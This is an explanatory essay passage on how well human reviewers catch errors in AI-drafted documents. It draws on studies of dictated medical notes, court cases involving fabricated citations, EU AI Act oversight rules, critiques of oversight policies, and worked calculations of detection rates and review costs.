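With a checklist, reviewers know what to look for, whatever the draft looks like. Checklists appear to help most with errors that reviewers wouldn't otherwise think to check for, such as the fabricated citation details that most of the NASA scientists missed until they had one. Listing the facts in a transcript also helped AI judges find omissions in clinical notes. But a checklist won't include errors its writer didn't anticipate, and a hurried reviewer can tick a box without doing the check.

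Automated checks before human review are most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a citation exists. They save the reviewer time, but they also leave fewer errors to find, which can lower the reviewer's detection rate. Suppose software removes four in five of the false statements before the reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 sees the draft. The share of false statements falls from 5% to 1%, and if the reviewer adjusts the threshold to match, the detection rate falls from 49% to 6%. The final text still improves, with about 0.9 false statements in 100 instead of the 2.6 left by review alone. However, the software catches nearly all of the errors that are caught, and an organisation that counted on the reviewer to catch half of the remaining ones would be badly mistaken.

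The reviewer may also assume that the software has checked more than it has. For example, a report that all 40 citations exist doesn't show whether the sources support the claims. The report would be safer if it listed the checks a person still has to do.

Planting errors is one way to keep reviewers expecting to find them. Airport security does something similar, using software to add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of bags. The threshold calculation predicts that raising the share of false statements from 1% to 5% would raise the detection rate from 6% to 49%, but would also raise false alarms from 0.4% to 13%. These figures come from a formula, not from a study of real reviewers. Planted errors could also improve sensitivity if they keep reviewers more attentive as well as more suspicious.

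Planted errors also let an organisation estimate its reviewers' detection rate. If a reviewer finds eight of 20 planted errors, the rate is 40%. If that reviewer also finds six real errors, the text probably contained about 15, of which about nine remain. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and Lijo cites work suggesting that detection rates estimated this way can be too high. Someone also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the text.

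### Dictated notes and the 7.8% figure

Older research on dictated medical notes gives some of the strongest evidence that review works. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. O'Kane and colleagues cite these figures for the effect of human review, but the original study shows that physicians were responsible for only a small part of the improvement.

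Zhou and colleagues studied 217 dictated notes from two US health care organisations. Speech-recognition software transcribed each one, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcription of the recording.

| Version of the notes | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
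|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's review | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists' edits cut significant errors by 91%, and the physicians' review then roughly halved what was left. The physicians saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, which were probably harder to find, so the difference doesn't prove that transcriptionists are better at finding errors. The transcriptionists also had better conditions, since correcting the text was their job and they had the recording. Physicians signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the edited version was ready, when they may have had only their memory to check it against. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* adds that Zhou and colleagues found signs that some clinicians do not review their notes thoroughly,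 if at all.

Careful readers with the right evidence still miss some errors. When two of the researchers' annotators independently marked the same 33 notes, each missed an average of 21.7% of the errors the other had found. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked were minor.

Speech-recognition errors can be easier to notice than hallucinations because many of them make no sense. For example, the software turned "lamotrigine therapy", treatment with an epilepsy drug, into "layman will try therapy". When an AI scribe adds an examination that never happened, the note still makes sense. Some speech-recognition errors were just as hard to notice. One physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

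## Whether human review is an effective safeguard

Organisations that use AI drafting tools often defend them by pointing out that a person approves every draft. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A person reviews each output before it takes effect.
2. That person has the means to find the errors.
3. The person uses those means.
4. The person can correct the output or stop it.
5. So few serious errors get through.

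The first four statements are about a particular workplace, so the argument may hold for a tool in one office but not in another.

### Testing the premises

Even if an organisation requires someone to review every draft, some people may not comply. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams describes, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations.

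Review can also be a formality. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty of them restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency could avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve". Software can help by blocking a letter until a named person has approved the final text, but this doesn't prove that the person read it. British data protection guidance treats a decision that a person has rubber-stamped as automated.

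Even a diligent reviewer may lack the means to find an error. The official with the ventilation memo can find out from a desk that a regulation doesn't exist, but needs other people's records to learn that an inspection never happened. Green adds an older argument from research on industrial automation, that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask those same people to check the machine. Green also thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one.

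This argument applies less well to drafts. Green writes mostly about algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and nobody can look up the answer on the day of the decision. Someone reviewing a draft memo can look up a regulation, which takes far less work than writing the memo. But Green's point applies to a claim about what inspectors usually accept, which takes seconds to write and might take weeks to check. Employers can sometimes give reviewers the means to check such claims, for example by keeping recordings for longer or paying for an hour of an engineer's time.

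Reviewers sometimes miss errors they are able to detect. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages missed two thirds of the planted errors, although they were qualified to catch them all. Workload may explain some of these failures. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which probably don't contain most of the errors.

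The workshops explored how people experience oversight, so they don't provide a detection rate. They suggest that employers are partly responsible for careless checking because they set the workload. People can do better in other conditions. For example, Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Reviewers of drafts usually have the power to correct them. A memo has no effect until someone sends it, and the official reviewing it can strike out any sentence. But reviewers may be unable or reluctant to use this power. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They also suggest that people may let a bad output stand if overriding it means filing a report they would find hard to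 justify.

Reviewers can also do harm by intervening. Green cites evidence that US judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which led to more people in detention. Deleting a sentence that nobody can verify is usually safer than overruling a risk score. The main danger is deleting a true and important warning, which creates an omission.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without numbers on how many errors people catch, because a person can use every available means of detection and still miss a large share.

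### An invented calculation with 1,000 drafts

The figures in this example are invented. An AI tool writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain one error each, and a person reviews all 1,000. All the unsupported claims in the table are false.

| Type of error | Errors before review | Detection rate | Errors caught | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | 20 | 95% | 19 | 1 |
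| Numerical error | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Unsupported claim | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |
| All | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |

Review catches 60% of the errors and reduces the share of flawed drafts from 5% to 2%. Unsupported claims make up a larger share of the errors that remain, 75% compared with 40% before review. A reader who checks a few references in the approved drafts will almost certainly find that they are real, and may then trust the unsupported claims too much.

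Now suppose that reviewers skip the simple check of looking up the references, and catch only the 10% of reference errors that look odd on the page. They catch two and miss 18, so 37 errors remain in total, and the overall detection rate falls from 60% to 26%.

These totals count every error equally, regardless of the harm it does. Suppose an unsupported claim does ten units of harm, a numerical error five and a fabricated reference one. The 50 errors would do 270 units of harm, and the 20 that remain after a full review would do 171. Review would prevent only 37% of the harm, although it catches 60% of the errors. If a fabricated reference did ten units of harm, as it might in a court filing, and an unsupported claim did one, the same review would prevent 83%.

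People also make mistakes in their own drafts, so the reviewed AI drafts should be compared with those. If staff used to let errors through in 3% of the documents they wrote themselves, the reviewed AI drafts are an improvement at 2%, but without the reference check they are worse, at 3.7%.

### When a second reviewer helps

An organisation that finds these figures too high might add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each catch half the errors, it is tempting to conclude that they catch 75% together, because the second should find half of what the first missed. That holds only if their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to find than any other. In general, the share that both miss is

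P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m₁ and m₂ at one half, the reviewers together catch 75% if ρ is 0, 62.5% if it is 0.5, and 50% if it is 1. In the last case, the second reviewer finds nothing new.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that half the errors are easy, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 10%. Each reviewer catches 50% overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, so they catch 59% of all errors. They would catch 75% if their misses were uncorrelated.

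A second review of the 1,000 drafts would also catch fewer errors than the overall detection rate of 60% suggests. If the second reviewer had the same detection rates as the first, and their misses were independent within each type of error, the 20 remaining errors would fall to about 13. Applying the overall rate would give eight. A specialist who read only the unsupported claims and caught 60% of the false ones would reduce the total to 11, so giving the second reviewer a different job can be better than repeating the first review.

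A second reviewer may also make the first less careful. Gaube and colleagues tried out their oversight framework on an AI hiring system and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. If sharing the job lowered each reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 29%, the two together would catch no more hallucinations than one reviewer working alone, even if their misses were independent.

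The EU's AI Act requires checks by two people in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Article 14 forbids acting on the result unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees the first one's approval may simply agree with it.

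### Errors that passed several people

In a Georgia divorce case, a lawyer and a judge both failed to catch invented precedents. Nimat Shahid asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband's side had improperly given notice by publication. *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025) reports that the husband's lawyer cited fictitious cases in reply, and that the trial court put two of them into its order refusing her request. The fictitious cases came to light only during the appeal. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and imposed a penalty for a frivolous motion (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*).

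The trial judge could have exposed both citations by checking whether the cases existed. Judges may skip this check because a lawyer has vouched for the citations by signing the brief. If that happened here, the judge's review wasn't independent of the lawyer's. The appeal court caught the error, but Shahid had to appeal to get a fair hearing of her request. A litigant who couldn't afford to appeal would have been left with the order.

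An arrest in Detroit, which involved facial recognition software rather than a language model, shows how little human review can achieve when the tool is poor. Police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong, according to Green, and later disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The police chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, but said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation.

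If only 4% of a tool's matches are right, even officers who are excellent reviewers would approve mostly wrong matches. Suppose they reject 90% of wrong matches and accept every right one. Out of 100 matches, they would accept all four right ones and about ten of the 96 wrong ones, so around 70% of the matches they approved would be wrong.

### What the law and professional rules require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many that employers, schools, lenders and police use, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

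They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues find it odd to single out this bias, because tiredness, low motivation and other biases can also defeat oversight. More seriously, awareness may not help much. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act a few weeks earlier to delay it. National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education is 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A tool that only drafts ventilation memos would probably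 not count as high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to the official's review. The act's separate duty to help staff understand AI already applies.

The article sets no minimum detection rate. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight, with some help from technical standards.

American lawyers already have a duty to check AI output. In a 2024 ethics opinion that Williams discusses, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and to verify its output as much as the tool and the task require. Lawyers may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". New York's rules on AI in court filings took effect on 1 June 2026. Anyone who signs a filing there, including people who represent themselves, certifies it and can be sanctioned if it contains fabricated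 cases.

Williams objects that these duties depend on evidence nobody has collected. A lawyer can't decide how much checking is enough without knowing how often a particular tool fails at a particular task, and the New York State Bar Association concedes that independent benchmarks are not available. A signature therefore shows that someone accepts responsibility for the filing, but not that the review was effective.

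The objection is weaker for citations than for legal arguments. A lawyer doesn't need an error rate to look up every case in a brief, and the threat of a fine is a good reason to do it. An overstated ruling or a missing precedent takes much longer to find, and for those errors the lawyer has to guess how much checking is enough.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. They make people feel safe about a tool that an agency might otherwise have rejected, and shift blame for its errors from the managers who chose it to the staff who operate it.

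Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assesses job seekers. When critics pointed to its limits, the agency called it only a "second opinion" that a person would review. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes decisions, in which case it needs to be accurate.

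Something similar could happen with the ventilation memo. A department that would never send out unchecked AI drafts might approve the tool because an official will review the drafts, without asking how many errors the official catches. If the invented inspection then misled a workshop owner, the official who signed the memo would probably be blamed, but the manager who bought the tool and allowed forty minutes for each review might not be.

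Sterz and colleagues reply that critics risk discarding what is useful in human oversight along with what is flawed. They describe the evidence as mixed, since some operators catch a system's errors and researchers are learning what helps them. Green's evidence also comes largely from predictions, which are harder to check than citations or sums, so his claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too broad for AI drafts. But the argument about blame doesn't depend on that claim, because even a reviewer who catches most errors can be blamed for a manager's bad decision.

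Green would keep people in the process, but he proposes that agencies justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public or an elected body approve it before use. A small firm could hardly do this for every drafting tool, but it could still follow the principle that anyone who relies on review as a safeguard has to show that it works.

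### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues try to say when oversight does work. They give four conditions, which for the official would mean:

- causal power: the official can change the memo or hold it back;
- epistemic access: the official knows enough about the memo and its risks to see what needs correcting;
- self-control: the official is alert and able to act on a decision;
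- fitting intentions: the official wants to prevent harm, not just clear a pile of drafts.

They argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. If the official has no way to discover that the inspection was invented, it would be unfair to hold the official responsible for missing it, even if the official signed off. They also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, including time pressure and conflicting roles. A lawyer who must review and file a brief by midnight has conflicting roles, because as a reviewer the lawyer might want to stop a document that they need to send as an advocate.

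The conditions are vague, however. Epistemic access requires "sufficient" knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is sufficient. They defend the vagueness on the grounds that different settings need different levels of oversight. The doctors in the message experiment could edit every draft and look up any guideline, and presumably wanted to protect patients. If the only evidence that they lacked sufficient knowledge is that they didn't notice the errors, the condition can't predict which reviews will fail. The conditions are still useful for finding out why a review failed. For example, if a clinician has no recording to compare with a note, telling them to be more careful won't help.

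Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework has three layers of oversight. In the first, someone checks single outputs in real time. In the second, someone else looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system. In the third, a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. The second layer can catch problems that no single reviewer would recognise. For example, a clinician who deletes an invented examination from an AI scribe's note of a telephone consultation may think the error is a one-off. An auditor who finds ten such notes can ask the supplier to fix the scribe, and the fix would prevent errors that later reviewers might miss.

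The framework includes a template for recording who checks what, when they should step in and whether they have the authority to do so. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These examples showed that people could use the template and that it exposed gaps, such as the unclear division of work in hiring. They didn't show that fewer people came to harm, which is how the framework defines effectiveness. Reviewers could still miss most errors in an organisation that had completed the whole template.

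Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of human oversight is hard to test and that poor oversight can create an illusion of control. They also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. For example, an official who has written fifty ventilation memos may notice that a draft lacks a section on solvents, while a successor who has only approved AI drafts may miss the omission. A detection rate that is good today could therefore be worse in five years.

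### Checking costs and time saved

Thorough checking can take more time than the tool saves. By the earlier estimate, a report with 40 cited claims takes more than three hours to check, so if the tool saved two hours of writing, the organisation would lose more than an hour on each such report.

Lijo works out the limits for GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI compares its models with human experts. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the speed-up is

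404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

If every draft is usable as it stands, the speed-up is 404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56, where 404 is the minutes an expert takes to do the task, 4.5 is the model's time and 109 is the review time. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. Newer models write better drafts, so their speed-up should be closer to 3.56. But even a perfect draft that appeared instantly would make the work only 3.7 times faster if the review still took 109 minutes. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error.

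Doctors face a smaller version of the same problem when they use AI to draft patient messages. Physician Tim Burdick says in Dartmouth's account that the drafts save his colleagues about 25% of their time on short messages. For longer ones, he guesses that the drafts bring a substantial benefit only if doctors need to change less than 30% of the text. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations to measure how much editing the drafts would need, but they did not measure how long doctors spent editing.

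Organisations can always save time by checking less, so Lijo suggests working out what an error would have to cost before the saving stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes for each extra error. It is worth using only if an error takes less than ten hours to correct. In the experiment where management consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly, the tool saved only about 48 minutes per extra error, and few clients would accept a wrong recommendation to save a consultant so little time.

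The same method can show whether a single check is worth doing. In the invented example, looking up the references catches 17 more errors. At ten minutes a draft, checking all 1,000 drafts takes 10,000 minutes, or about 590 minutes for each extra error caught. A law firm facing fines and an angry client would readily spend that time, but a department writing internal notes might not. Software that flagged the few suspicious references for a person to look up would make the check worthwhile for both.

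### What evidence a deployer would need

Green says agencies should assume that oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. He recommends running experiments on how people use the tool, first with ordinary participants and then with practitioners, and monitoring how practitioners use it after the agency adopts it. Williams identifies three things to measure: how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm.

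A department that wanted to rely on review of its ventilation memos could first have people with more time and better sources than its usual reviewers check a sample of unreviewed drafts. They would look for every error and sort the errors by type and seriousness. The department could then plant similar errors in other drafts and give these to its usual reviewers under their normal workload. It would need to record the errors caught, the false alarms and the time spent on each draft.

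A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch five of 20 planted unsupported claims, the measured rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If they catch 25 of 100, the range narrows to 17–35%. The department would need 100 planted errors of each type, because an overall rate can hide a type that reviewers almost never catch.

It would also need to audit memos that reviewers had approved. If an audit of k memos chosen at random finds no errors, the department can be 95% confident that the true share of flawed memos is below

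1 − 0.05^(1/k)

An organisation would need 149 clean audits in a row to show that fewer than 2% of approved memos are flawed. Lijo uses the same formula to work out when an organisation could safely stop reviewing. In the earlier example, where an error that gets through wastes 600 minutes, review saves more time than it takes unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. An organisation would need 352 clean audits to show that its error rate is below that level.

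Auditors who use only the reviewers' methods will miss the same errors, so the figure they report will be too low. For a memo like the official's, they would have to phone the workshop to ask whether the inspection took place and what is in the store room. The results would apply only to the tool and the kind of memo tested. Williams notes that models can change even under the same version name, so the department would have to repeat the tests periodically. It should also decide in advance what result would make it stop using the tool.
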